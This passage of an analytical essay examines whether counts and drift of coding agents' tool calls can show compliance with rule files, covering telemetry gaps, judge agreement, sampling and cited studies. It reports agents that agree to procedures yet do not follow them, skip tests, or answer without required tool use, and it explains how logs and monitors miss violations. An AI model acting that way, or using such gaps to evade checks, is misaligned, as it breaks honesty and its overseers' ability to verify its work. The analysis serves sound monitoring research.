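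Existing code also contains no commands to intercept, so the figure presumably excludes the 296 checks on commands, the largest group. A model wrote the rule files from each project's documentation and settings, and real files may be vaguer.

In a further experiment, an agent attempted 300 tasks. When it received errors from the checks and had up to five rounds to correct its work, 88.3% of its final results contained no violation, compared with 67.0% when it had only the rule file. But the same checks also scored the results. An agent that removes every error a check reports will score well on that check even if the check implements the rule incorrectly. The experiment shows that agents respond to this feedback, but Sharma would have needed labels from another source to show that they followed the rules more often.

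### Asking a model or a person

Some rules, such as "Prefer the smallest change that fixes the cause", require judgement that a script cannot provide. A model or a developer can read the rule, the bug report and the changed lines and decide whether the agent complied. The obvious way to test these verdicts is to collect several and see how often they agree.

Raw agreement can mislead, because judges who nearly always give the same answer will agree often even if they pay no attention to the case. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that would arise by chance:

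κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two judges. On the 384 possible violations, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with Sharma's human reviewers 85.42% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61.

Cao and colleagues had much less success with a harder question. They asked three models to explain the first violation in each of 600 sessions where their log test had found one. One label recorded whether the unauthorised step had served the task. The models agreed on this label 92.4% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.045. Kappa was low because the combined verdicts gave the same label to 97.4% of the violations, which made agreement by chance very likely. The kappa formula implies chance agreement of about 92.0%, only 0.4 points below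 the observed rate.

Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is more reliable when most labels are the same, was 0.921. Both statistics are correct because the judges did agree, but the sample contained so few exceptions that it hardly tested whether they could recognise one.

A second label, for the reason behind the failure, had a kappa of 0.085. It is unclear how much lopsided labels also contributed to this low value. Cao and colleagues call the exercise exploratory and did not compare the models with human judges. The log test had already settled whether a violation occurred, so these results are also little evidence of whether models can recognise one. The model judges had to say why the agent broke the rule, which is closer to asking about honouring than about compliance. An operator who wants to know why an agent broke a rule shouldn't rely on one model's reading of the trace.

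Other measures of compliance are usually checked against human verdicts, but people can judge only what they are shown. Shin asked non-expert volunteers to sort 29 pairs of sessions into genuine, partial and false compliance. They saw only the agent's written text, with no tool log. Agreement was low among the nine who had no other information (Fleiss' kappa = 0.130). The majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions that had complied.

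Random guessing among three answers would have got about five of the 15 right, so the volunteers must have leaned towards suspicion or the middle category rather than guessed at random. Six models given the same text averaged between 40% and 53% across all the pairs.

Shin offers a mathematical explanation based on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that nobody can extract more information about the agent's actions from a text than the text contains. The theorem doesn't determine how much the text contains. A reply that quotes a different detail from each of the 50 files contains more of that information than a reply of "All files checked". In practice, reviewers who have to judge a procedure need the log, and an agent's own account of what it did is a poor substitute.

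Checking rules about results can also require information beyond the result itself. For example, a reviewer who reads "Fix crash in Marsh order" needs the customer table to tell whether Marsh is a customer or a product.

People still disagree when they have all the evidence, as the two experts in the study by Tang and colleagues did. Many studies avoid this problem by using only one reader, as Voria and colleagues did for their 94 scripts and Cao and colleagues did for their 20 tasks. One careful reader may be adequate for a narrow question, but these studies can't measure how often a second reader would have disagreed.

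### What a reference label has to report

A reference label is the direct verdict used to check a proxy. All four methods produce some wrong labels, so a label needs some information attached before it can serve as a reference.

Suppose the shop's team wants labels for its test rule. It first writes down how it interprets the rule: the full suite must run after the last edit and pass before the commit. It also specifies the trace, with arguments and results, as the evidence. The team then checks a sample of 400 commits and finds that the agent kept the rule in 310 and broke it in 70. In the other 20, a script started the tests but the log cut off its output, so the team can't determine whether they passed.

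If all 20 undecided commits were violations, the compliance rate would be 310/400, or 77.5%. If none were, it would be 330/400, or 82.5%. The team should report this range and the number of undecided commits. A check that can return only "compliant" or "violation" would hide the undecided commits, and one that returns "compliant" whenever it finds no violation would report 82.5% as if it were certain.

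Next, someone has to reread a sample of the verdicts, both passes and failures, with the full evidence. Rereading only the failures, as in Sharma's review, reveals false alarms but no missed violations. Reading the script helps to find faults such as the hardcoded example, but it doesn't show how often they change a verdict. If two people reread the same commits, the team should report how often they agreed and how often each verdict occurred. Without the verdict frequencies, readers can't tell whether 92% agreement is better than chance.

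The labels must also be independent of whatever they are meant to test. A check can't supply the labels if the agent has already corrected its work in response to it. A judge can't supply them either if it sees the monitor's score before giving its verdict.

Finally, each rule needs its own result. Kinnard, in *Same Instruction File, Same Score, Completely Different Failures*, compares two simulated agents that both score 70% on a file of ten rules. One uses a forbidden data type and leaves out the tests, while the other misnames a variable and writes a file that is too long. Kinnard's checking tool, RuleProbe, also lists the rules it cannot check. He estimates that it might be able to verify 12 of the rules in a 30-rule file. A score based on those 12 should not be presented as a score for the whole file.

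Premise 2 is therefore true of only some rules. The shop can get good labels for the pnpm rule and the test rule from a few hundred occasions, a script and a person who checks some of the script's results. Labelling compliance with the customer data rule also requires access to the customer table. Labels for "Prefer the smallest change that fixes the cause" can be no more reliable than the agreement between the developers who assign them.

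## What tool-use records keep and which rules they can show

Premise 3 holds that the record contains whatever decides compliance. This depends on the rule and on how much of the session the record keeps. Here is the session in which the shop's agent fixed the order page, at six levels of detail:

| Record | What it shows of the session |
|---|---|
| Counts of tool names | Bash 3, Read 1, Edit 1 |
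| Names in order | Read, Bash, Edit, Bash, Bash |
| Names and arguments | The last two Bash calls were `pnpm test` and `git commit` |
| Names, arguments and results | All 212 tests passed before the commit |
| Full trace | What the user asked for and what the agent replied |
| State of the outside world | The commit as Git stored it, and the shop's list of customers |

Each of the first five records contains everything in the ones above it. The last record comes from outside the agent's log, so someone has to fetch it separately.

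### Two sessions with the same counts

Suppose a harness gives the agent four tools named read, edit, test and commit. In one session, the agent calls each tool once, in that order. In another, it calls read, edit, commit, test. Each tool gets 25% of the calls in both sessions, so the tool-use distributions are identical, but only the first session follows the rule to run the tests before every commit.

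Four different calls can come in 24 orders, and the test run falls between the edit and the commit in only 4 of them. The number of possible orders grows quickly with the length of the session. A request averages about eleven calls. If five are to Bash, four to Read and two to Edit, they can come in 6,930 orders.

With this harness, the order of tool names is enough to tell the two sessions apart. But Claude Code has no separate test or commit tool and runs both commands through Bash, so both sessions are recorded as Read, Edit, Bash, Bash. The record must also include the arguments to show which Bash call ran the tests and which made the commit.

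Tool names alone cannot show whether an agent followed the rule to read a file before editing it, even though Claude Code has separate Read and Edit tools. A Read followed by an Edit could mean that the agent read `format.ts` and then edited it, or that it read `format.ts` and then edited `checkout.ts`. To tell these apart, a monitor needs the file paths. It also needs the shell commands, because an agent can print a file with `cat` in Bash and then edit it without calling Read.

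Tool-call arguments alone are not enough to check some rules either. If the rule is to commit only when the tests pass, an agent that saw 212 passes and an agent that saw twelve failures could have issued the same commands, and only the test results would distinguish them.

### One shell tool, thousands of acts

Zhu and colleagues observed 54 different tools in their Claude Code traces and 31 in their Codex traces. The record is less detailed than these counts suggest, because three tools received over 80% of each agent's calls, much as in the group's larger public collection. The shell alone received 47.0% of Claude Code's calls and 64.6% of Codex's.

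The shell can start any program on the machine. An agent uses it to run tests, install packages, commit changes, query a database or delete a folder, and a record of tool names lists all of these as Bash. The pnpm rule depends on which of two shell commands the agent ran, and such a record can't distinguish them.

Even the duration of a call depends on more than the tool's name. In the same traces, Claude Code's Bash calls took from milliseconds to minutes, so Zhu and colleagues recommend also using what the agent asked the tool to do when predicting how long a call will take. Codex's second most common tool, `write_stdin`, accounts for 21.7% of its calls. The agent uses it both to wait for an earlier command to finish and to interrupt one, so the name alone doesn't show whether the agent waited for the tests or stopped them.

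The shell can also do some of the same jobs as the specialised tools. WebFetch, which retrieves web pages, made up 1.7% of Claude Code's tool calls. If the shop banned web access, a month without a WebFetch call would not show that the agent had obeyed, because it could have fetched pages with `curl` in Bash.

Analysts can lose further detail when they simplify the data. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for adding tools. SyFI TraceLab merges all MCP tools into one category in its chart of tool counts, because the individual names are long and rare. A shop could not use that chart to check a ban on one MCP tool, such as one that issues refunds.

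Even the full command sometimes doesn't show what the agent did. `pnpm run release` runs whatever the project's settings define as a release, which might include tests, a commit and a call to npm. A reader of the log needs the settings as they stood when the agent ran the command.

### The data-processing inequality

The two sessions illustrate a general theorem of information theory. Let *C* be 1 if the agent complied and 0 if it did not, let *T* be the trace, and let *S* be a summary that a program computes from *T* alone. The mutual information between *C* and *T* is the amount by which seeing the trace reduces uncertainty about compliance:

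I(C; T) = H(C) − H(C | T)

Here H(C) is the uncertainty beforehand and H(C | T) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the trace. Both are in bits, and a yes-or-no question with even odds has an uncertainty of one bit. The data-processing inequality states that

I(C; S) ≤ I(C; T)

Anyone who has the trace *T* can compute the summary *S*, so adding *S* to *T* provides no new information about *C*, and I(C; T) = I(C; T, S). The right-hand side equals I(C; S) + I(C; T | S), where the second term is the information about *C* that the trace provides beyond the summary. This term can't be negative, so I(C; S) can't be larger than I(C; T).

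Suppose that half of the agent's sessions follow the order read, edit, test, commit, and the other half follow the order read, edit, commit, test. The trace records this order, so it provides the full bit of information about whether a session followed the rule to test before committing. The counts of each action provide no information about compliance because they are the same in every session, so applying a larger model or a more sophisticated statistic to them would not help.

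The agent might instead usually break the rule by skipping the tests altogether. If, out of 100 sessions, it complies in 50, never runs the tests in 40, and runs them after the commit in 10, then a count of zero test calls identifies 40 of the 50 violations with no false alarms. In the other 60 sessions, the odds of compliance are five to one, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty per session. The counts therefore provide 1 − 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.61 bits per session, well over half of what the trace provides.

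The inequality sets the same upper limit on the counts in both cases. How close the counts come to that limit depends on how the agent fails, so a team that doesn't know this can't know how useful its counts are.

Even a very short summary can keep everything needed to check a particular rule. A script could read the trace and record only whether the agent ran tests before every commit. That record would be enough to check the testing rule, but useless for checking the pnpm rule. The inequality also doesn't limit a monitor that has a second source of information. Someone who compares commit messages with the customer table can learn more than the trace contains, because the customer table is not computed from the trace.

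Shin uses the inequality to argue for the much stronger claim that no human or model, now or in the future, can detect from an agent's text alone whether it followed a procedure. His theorem concerns *b* − E[*b* | *y*], where *b* is what the agent did, *y* is its text, and E[*b* | *y*] is the best prediction of *b* from *y*. This difference is the part of the behaviour that the text does not predict, so by definition nobody can recover it from the text. The theorem does not determine how large it is.

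The part of an agent's actions that can't be predicted from its text can be zero even when its words and actions disagree completely. Shin's "compliance gap" is the rate at which a model agrees to a procedure minus the rate at which it follows it. Claude Sonnet 4's gap in the default sessions was 100 percentage points, since it always agreed and never complied. If it always behaves this way, anyone who knows its record can correctly predict, every time it agrees, that it will not comply. They would need logs from some sessions to learn this pattern, but after that the text would be enough.

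Shin's experiment is also weak evidence for the stronger claim. The six model judges averaged at most 53% accuracy, and the best result was 60%. A judge that answered "genuine compliance" every time would have scored 52%, because 15 of the 29 sessions had complied. The best score corresponds to about 17 correct answers, only two more than that. Shin concludes that the models recovered part of the truth, which would contradict a claim that detection is impossible, but he bases this on the wrong comparison, the 33% expected from random guesses among three answers. He calls the results preliminary, and they don't establish how much information, if any, the text contained.

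An agent's text is stronger evidence that it followed a procedure when following the procedure changes what the agent can write. If an agent is told to open 50 files one at a time, a reply that quotes a detail from each file shows that it had access to their contents. But the reply is poor evidence that the agent followed the instruction, because an agent that loaded all 50 files in one batch could quote the same details.

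### What gets exported by default

Claude Code sends nothing to an organisation's own monitoring system until someone turns the export on. Anthropic divides the export into metrics (running totals), log events (descriptions of individual prompts and tool results) and traces (still in beta). A "trace" here is a tree of timed steps that leaves out most content by default, rather than the full record of a session.

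A team that exports only metrics doesn't even get a tool-use distribution, because no metric counts calls to Bash or Read. It does get a count of the agent's commits, which is the denominator of the compliance rate for the test rule, but the metrics don't provide the numerator.

The log events include tool names and times by default, but Claude Code replaces the name of every user-configured MCP tool with "mcp_tool", according to Anthropic's documentation. A default export therefore can't show whether the agent called the shop's refund tool or its stock lookup.

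The rest of the record needs additional settings:

| Record | Claude Code's export | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and times | On once log events are on, except for users' own MCP tools | Name recommended |
| Arguments | Needs a setting for tool details | Opt-in |
| Results | Needs the tracing beta and a setting for tool content | Opt-in |
| Users' messages and the agent's replies | Needs further settings | Opt-in |
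| State of the outside world | Mostly absent | Outside their scope |

Claude Code exports its data using OpenTelemetry, an open standard. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define common field names so that monitoring software can read data from different agents. The conventions advise against recording instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because this material is often large and sensitive. For production systems, they recommend storing it separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the telemetry. This arrangement would suit the shop, because a script with access to the protected store could check each rule and export only the verdict.

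The setting for tool details adds shell commands, file paths and the real names of MCP tools to the export. It also adds the identifier of each successful commit, which the team can use to look up the message and the changed lines in Git. Shell commands arrive in full, but Claude Code cuts other arguments at 512 characters each. If the agent writes a long commit message to a file and then commits from that file, a customer's name near the end of the message could be missing from the export, although it would still be in Git.

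The results are also limited in size, to 60 KB by default. A test program usually prints its summary last, so if the export keeps only the beginning of a long output, it loses the most important line. The success flag in the log events is a partial substitute, because a test command normally ends with an error status when a test fails. But agents often shorten the output with a command such as `pnpm test | tail -5`. Unless the shell is configured otherwise, the flag then shows only whether `tail` succeeded, which it nearly always does.

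Events can also end up in the wrong order. Claude Code numbers its events, but the numbering restarts when a developer resumes a session. A team that sorts only by number could place a test run after a commit when the test ran first. Anthropic recommends sorting by time and using the numbers only to break ties.

### Gaps and samples

The telemetry that reaches the monitoring system may also differ from what the documentation describes. For *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents*, Kovrr (2026) ran five coding agents on the same task and recorded their telemetry. Kovrr sells a product that fills gaps in such data, and the test covered only six sessions, so its results are best treated as a list of things to check.

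Two of Kovrr's findings matter for checking prohibitions. The share of fields with standard OpenTelemetry names ranged from 5% to 100% between agents, so a search for forbidden commands written for one agent may find nothing for another, which looks like perfect compliance. Kovrr also found that, in its captures, the software did not match its documentation on when it exports data and whether it includes prompts. A team can test its own setup by running a harmless forbidden command, such as `npm --version`, in a test session and checking that the monitor reports it.

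Kovrr also argues that agent telemetry records what an agent attempted, not what happened as a result. The warning is sound, but the claim doesn't hold for all telemetry. The output of `git commit` usually includes the new commit's identifier, which is decent evidence that the commit exists, though an export without results may show only that the agent ran the command. Claude Code also records a separate event when a user refuses a call. If a user blocks an `npm install`, the agent has broken a rule against trying to use npm, but not a rule that only forbids running it.

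Sampling also leaves gaps. Claude Code's log events are not a sample, but many tracing systems keep only a fraction of what they receive to save money. Kovrr reports that Dapper, the tracing system Google described in 2010, kept one trace in 1,024. Sampling does little harm when the failure is common. If the agent skips the tests before 40% of its commits, a random sample of 1,000 commits will usually give an estimate within three percentage points of the true rate.

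For rare violations the outcome is very different. Suppose the agent puts a customer's name in 20 commit messages in a year, each in a separate trace. At Dapper's rate, the chance that the sample contains even one of them is

1 − (1023/1024)²⁰ ≈ 1.9%

The team would have to keep about 14% of all traces to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20, and nearly all traces to catch all 20.

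It also matters what the system samples. Keeping each tool call with a probability of 10% breaks up the sequences that rules about order depend on. Even if the agent ran the tests exactly once before every commit, 90% of the sampled commits would have no test run beside them. Keeping or dropping whole traces is better, but Claude Code starts a new trace with every user message. If a developer wrote "fix the order page", looked at the result and then wrote "commit it", the tests and the commit would be in different traces. A 10% sample that chose each trace independently would keep both only 1% of the time. For rules about order, the team should sample whole sessions.

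### Which record can decide which rule

The table below gives the least detailed record that can show whether an agent followed each kind of rule, assuming the record is complete. The third column is for a hypothetical harness in which every kind of act has its own tool, and the fourth is for an agent like Claude Code that does most of its work through a shell. Two of the shop's rules are split into parts, because "Use pnpm, not npm" contains both a requirement and a prohibition, and the improved test rule adds a condition.

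| Kind of rule | Example | Separate tools | One shell tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required act | Use pnpm | Counts | Arguments |
| Prohibition | Do not use npm | Counts | Arguments |
| Order | Run the tests before every commit | Names in order | Arguments |
| Order for the same object | Read a file before editing it | Arguments | Arguments |
| Condition | Commit only if the tests pass | Results | Results |
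| Content | Never put customer data in a commit message | Arguments and the customer table | Arguments and the customer table |
| Judgement | Prefer the smallest change that fixes the cause | Full trace, the code and a competent reader | Full trace, the code and a competent reader |

As the first two rows show, counts of tool use can settle whether an agent followed a rule about using a tool at all, provided that the tool is the only way to do the thing in question. If using npm required a tool called `npm`, one call to it would prove that the agent violated a ban on npm, and a complete record with no such call would prove compliance. For the requirement, the team must also know that the agent had something to install, since otherwise the rule never applied.

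None of the shop's five rules meets that condition in Claude Code, so the default export can't show whether any of them was followed, and premise 3 is false for all five. Adding the arguments makes premise 3 true, in ordinary sessions, for the pnpm rule, the reading rule and the plain version of the test rule. These are also the three rules that a script can check, so turning on the setting for tool details is probably the easiest improvement the shop can make. The main objection is privacy, since the commands may contain the customer data that the shop is trying to protect.

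A rule's condition may depend on something that no tool call records. To check the rule "Ask before deleting a file unless the user has already agreed", a monitor needs the conversation, because the user's agreement is in a message. Without the conversation, a permitted deletion looks the same as a forbidden one.

The tool log may matter less for content rules, since the team can check its commit messages in Git. The log helps when the team wants to know which session a message came from or whether the agent had read customer records before writing it.

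More logging does not solve the problem for the last row. Even a complete session trace, which shows the lines the agent changed and the alternatives it mentioned, doesn't show whether a smaller change would have fixed the cause. A developer has to work that out from the code.

### What a finite record can confirm or refute

Even a complete record ends at some point, and some rules are about what happens after that. Runtime verification, which checks running programs against formal rules, has a theory of what one can conclude from the part of a run observed so far. The theory builds on a distinction between safety and liveness properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a standard formal treatment of this distinction.

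A rule is a safety property if every breach becomes irreversible at some definite point. "Do not use npm" is one, because once the agent runs an npm command, nothing it does later can undo the breach. "Run the tests before every commit" is another, because running the tests after committing untested code doesn't repair the breach. A monitor can detect a breach of a safety rule as soon as it happens, but it can't confirm compliance while the session is still running.

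A rule is a liveness property if it's never too late to satisfy, as with "run the linter at some point." The first linter run confirms compliance, but until then the monitor can't report a breach because the agent may still run the linter. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of this formal kind is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

For some rules, a monitor can never establish either compliance or a violation. Suppose an agent handles the shop's bug reports indefinitely, under the rule that every report must eventually get an answer. No finite record can confirm compliance, since the next report may go unanswered, or refute it, since an answer to the oldest report may still arrive. Researchers call a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would settle the verdict, so this rule is not monitorable. "Answer every report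 within 24 hours" is monitorable, because a late answer can't undo a missed deadline. Rule writers can often make a rule checkable by adding a deadline.

Coding sessions usually end, so most rules about a single session can eventually be checked. The team still has to choose when a session counts as over, because a developer can resume a Claude Code session days later under the same identifier. If the monitor reports on Monday that the agent never ran the linter, a linter run on Wednesday could make the report wrong. A rule that the agent must run the linter before each commit avoids this problem, since the monitor can reach a final result at each commit.

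All of this assumes that the log contains every relevant event. When it has gaps, the errors depend on the kind of rule. For a prohibition, a recorded npm command still proves a breach, but the absence of one no longer proves compliance. For a required act, a recorded linter run still proves that the agent ran the linter, but a missing one may only mean that the log lost it. For rules about order, the error depends on which event is missing. If the log omits a test run, a compliant commit looks like a violation. If it omits an edit made after the tests, a violation looks like compliance. If it omits the commit, it doesn't show that the rule applied.

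What a log omits matters more than how much it omits. A log that loses 5% of calls at random will probably still record some npm use by an agent that runs npm every day. But a log that contains 99% of calls and never shows the commands inside setup scripts will miss every npm command in those scripts, however long the team collects data.

Suppose the shop's log for one month contains 500 commands that install packages, all with pnpm, and 20 runs of a setup script whose contents it doesn't record. The log supports the claim that the agent used pnpm for all 500 recorded commands, but not that it never used npm, because the script might have run npm in any of its 20 runs. The team could read the script or look for traces that npm leaves behind. `npm install` writes `package-lock.json` by default, so a new copy in the project would be good evidence that something had run npm. Its absence would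 be weaker evidence of compliance, since a script can delete the file before it finishes.

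## Why a change in tool use is not a violation

Premise 4 holds that the proxy changes when compliance changes, and only then. Counts of tool calls leave out the order and arguments of the calls, which most rules depend on. Drift in the counts could still be a useful proxy if violations usually changed them and little else did. Testing this requires a measure of drift, and cases where we know both how tool use changed and whether the agent broke a rule.

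### Two measures of drift

Shannon entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its calls over its tools. If *p*ᵢ is the share of calls that goes to tool *i*, the entropy of the distribution *P* is

H(P) = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is 0 when every call goes to one tool and ln *n* when the agent divides its calls evenly among *n* tools. The session on the order page, with 60% Bash, 20% Read and 20% Edit, has an entropy of

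−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.950 nats

Suppose the agent spends the next month in an old part of the shop's code, where it has to read a lot before it can change anything. Its calls are now 20% Bash, 60% Read and 20% Edit. The entropy is still 0.950, because the formula ignores which tool has which share. A monitor that tracked only entropy would show no drift, even though Read's share had tripled.

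Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing the two distributions tool by tool. If *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*,

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, or 0.693 nats, when they share no tools. *M* is 40% Bash, 40% Read and 20% Edit, which has an entropy of 1.055 nats. Subtracting the two months' mean entropy of 0.950 nats gives a divergence of 0.105 nats.

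### Drift without violations, and violations without drift

An agent's tool use can change or stay the same, and in either case the agent can keep its rules or break them. All four combinations can happen at the shop:

| | The agent keeps its rules | The agent breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use changes | It reads more because the code is unfamiliar | It stops running the full tests before it commits |
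| Tool use stays the same | It does the same work in the same way | It runs the full tests after the commit, or installs packages with npm |

The month of extra reading, which had a divergence of 0.105 nats, belongs in the top left cell. An example for the top right cell is the session on the order page with the test run at 10:02:58 removed. The agent then commits an untested change, and its four remaining calls are 50% Bash, 25% Read and 25% Edit. If every session went this way, the agent would break the test rule at every commit, yet the divergence from the baseline would be only 0.005 nats. The harmless reading produces about twenty times as much divergence, so any threshold low enough to flag the missing tests would also flag the reading.

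The entropy rises from 0.950 to 1.040 when the tests disappear, because Bash calls no longer outnumber calls to the other tools by as much. A detector that flags falls in entropy, as the one from Aegis does, would not flag this agent.

Drift can also mean that compliance has improved. Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, so it would be the same 0.005 nats if the agent had always skipped the tests and began to run them after the owner reworded the rule. This is realistic, since Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents tested more when they had a rule file.

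Violations that leave the tool use unchanged are the hardest case for premise 4. A commit takes one Bash call whether or not its message contains a customer's name. An agent that has broken a rule since the first day also shows no drift, because the violations are already in the baseline.

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, found a steady violation of this sort. They gave seven models 1,514 questions about files, databases and documents, and told each model that computed values must come from code it had run on the data. GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the questions without using any tool. A monitor that used those sessions as its baseline would flag nothing if GPT-5.5 behaved the same way next month. Checking the log against the rule itself would reveal the problem, since a computed answer with no tool call before it can't have come from code. Answers given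 without a tool were also less accurate. Across all seven models, they were right 6.7% of the time, compared with 43.5% for answers from sessions with at least one tool call.

So premise 4 fails in both directions. Tool use can change a great deal while compliance stays the same, and it can also barely change when compliance does. How often each happens in practice depends on how common the ordinary causes of drift are, and published analyses give some idea of that.

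### The tau-bench sessions

Aegis ran its detector on logs from tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service requests for a retailer or an airline. The agents used two older models, GPT-4o and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The detector compares the first four calls in a session with the last four, so a session needs at least eight calls, and 812 of the 1,960 sessions had that many. In about 323 of those 812 sessions (39.8%, or 16.5% of all sessions), the entropy fell by at least 0.3 nats from the first group to the last, which Aegis counts as a collapse.

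The post describes the threshold of 0.3 as roughly 26% of the maximum, ln 4. In fact 0.3 ÷ 1.386 is about 22%. The slip is harmless, but a more serious problem comes from the size of the windows. Four calls can be divided among tools in only five ways:

| Calls to each tool | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.562 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.693 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 1.040 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1.386 |

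Every drop in entropy is the difference between two of these values, so the three smallest possible drops are 0.131 (from 0.693 to 0.562), 0.347 and 0.477.

Aegis reports a histogram of drops in agents' range of tools, with a tall bar near zero, a second peak around 0.4 and almost nothing in between. It concludes that agents either keep their range or lose it abruptly. But most values in that gap were impossible for any session. The second peak is probably made up of sessions with drops of exactly 0.347 or 0.477. Since 39.8% of the scored sessions had a drop of at least 0.3 and 12.1% had one of at least 0.5, 27.7% must have had one of these two values. Agents that narrowed their tool use gradually would produce the same gap, so the histogram is poor evidence that the change is sudden. The 0.3 threshold is also less precise than it looks, because any value from 0.14 to 0.34 would have given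 the same 39.8%.

Windows this short also produce large drops by chance. If an agent picked every call at random, with fixed chances of 60% for Bash, 20% for Read and 20% for Edit, the entropy of its last four calls would be at least 0.3 nats below that of its first four in about 28% of sessions. It would be at least 0.3 nats above in another 28%. The chance rate for tau-bench would be different, because its agents have other tools and don't choose them at random. But Aegis reports neither a chance rate nor the number of equally large rises, so it's unclear how much of the 39.8% reflects a real change.

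Some of the drop probably reflects a real change in tool use. The average drop was close to zero in sessions of eight calls and about 0.6 nats in sessions of 26 or more, whereas an agent that never changed would average zero at any length. The likely reason, which Aegis itself suggests, is that customer service work narrows naturally. The agent first has to find the customer and the order, and then uses a few tools to carry out the request. In the most extreme example in the post, the agent calls four different lookup tools and later calls `get_order_details` four times. The tool names don't show whether it was checking four orders for one customer or the same order four times.

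The post's example of a stable session has the opposite problem. The agent begins by looking up the customer and an order, and ends by checking a product, exchanging an item and using a tool called `think` twice. The first four calls and the last four each contain one tool used twice and two tools used once, so entropy does not drop and the post describes the diversity as preserved. But the two groups have no tool in common, so their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.693 nats, the highest possible value, and whether the session counts as having drifted depends on which statistic is used.

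The post highlights that 48.2% of Claude sessions collapsed on the retail tasks, compared with 28.1% of GPT-4o sessions. On the airline tasks the order reversed, with 31.6% for Claude and 36.1% for GPT-4o, although the GPT-4o figure comes from only 61 sessions. Aegis did not match the sessions by length, so Claude's higher retail figure may partly reflect longer sessions, and Aegis explicitly declines to conclude that Claude is worse. The analysis did not measure whether the agents followed their instructions, so these percentages cannot support or refute a claim about compliance.

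### Ordinary causes of drift

The phase of a task explains much of the drift within a session. Between sessions, the kind of task and the harness matter at least as much. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built a small automaton, a map of which steps can follow which, from each of twelve public collections of agent traces. Each state represents the agent's last step, such as a search or an edit, and its exits are the steps that came next in the traces used to build the map. They then replayed other traces through the map and recorded the share of steps it allowed.

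New traces from the same collection scored at least 0.997, and traces from other collections scored between 0.00 and 0.51, so the score separated every pair of collections perfectly. This was an easy test because the collections cover different work in different harnesses. A map built from web browsing, for example, does not include a telephone company's diagnostic tool. In a harder test, Cho and colleagues replaced a tenth of the steps with random steps from the same collection, and the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.82. The score therefore depends on the sequence of steps as well as their names.

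The same replay score could not tell failed sessions from successful ones. Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a worse score than a randomly chosen success. On the customer service tasks, failed and successful sessions produced the same map and differed only in how often the agents took each step.

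A classifier trained on labelled examples did better. Using only counts of each step, it reached an average AUROC of 0.679 across eight collections. It scored just 0.553 on ATBench, which is the closest to a test of rule compliance because it is the only collection labelled for safety instead of task success. With a fuller set of features, the classifier reached 0.894 on ATBench and 0.941 on another collection, so traces contain a good deal of information about how a session went. But those features included message lengths and error rates, which tool names don't provide, and the classifier needed hundreds of labelled sessions. A drift score, which has no labels to learn from, shows only that sessions are unusual, and unusual sessions in this study mostly came from a different task or harness.

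A useful signal can still work poorly as a monitor. Cho and colleagues tried two simple rules for stopping coding sessions that were going to fail. The rules scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that flagging every session would have scored 0.914, because 84.3% of the sessions failed.

A new model can also change tool use. In the customer service collections, a map built from one model's traces allowed between 96% and 99% of the steps in another's, and Cho and colleagues infer that the harness and the tasks shape behaviour more than the model does. This seems right about which steps are possible, but the models took those steps at different rates, and a tool-use distribution records rates. The seven models that Sourati and colleagues tested had identical tools and instructions but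 differed widely in how much they used the tools. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ran at least one tool for almost every question, while GPT-5.4 answered 24% of the questions without any. A team that switched models would see its distribution change immediately, even though the rule file had not changed.

Changes to the prompt have similar effects. In part of the same study, the experimenters added a description of the available data to the prompt, along with an instruction to verify every entry using tools. Tool calls and other model calls fell by 22% to 30% across the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, the weakest models that still used their tools regularly, gave up less often, and their accuracy rose by 4.6 points. The three strongest models often took the description as the answer and stopped checking. Opus 5.5 used no tools in 73 runs where it had used them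 before, and used tools in 11 runs where it previously had not. When the strong models stopped checking, their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. So a similar fall in calls was efficient work in some models and a breach of the instruction to verify in others.

### Context compaction

An agent's behaviour often drifts during long sessions because the harness shortens the agent's history. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and every step adds more, so many harnesses replace older parts of the record with a summary, a process called context compaction. This changes what the agent can see of its earlier work, which may affect what it does next.

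Sourati and colleagues tested a strong form of compaction, where the agent keeps only a short working memory and rewrites it after every step. The memory holds the goal, the completed steps, the values computed so far and any open questions. Averaged over all the tasks, compaction changed accuracy by at most two points in each group of models. It changed tool use much more. Every group repeated more actions, and on one benchmark of business questions, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 or more model calls, compared with none without compaction.

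In one case, GPT-5.5 had recorded its answer by the ninth call, then took about 300 more actions to verify it. It still had the answer, and 81% of the repeated actions by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 rechecked a value that was still in the working memory. Any drift monitor would flag such a session, and the session's owner would want to know, since those runs cost eight times as much. But rechecking an answer isn't a violation unless there is a rule about cost or repetition.

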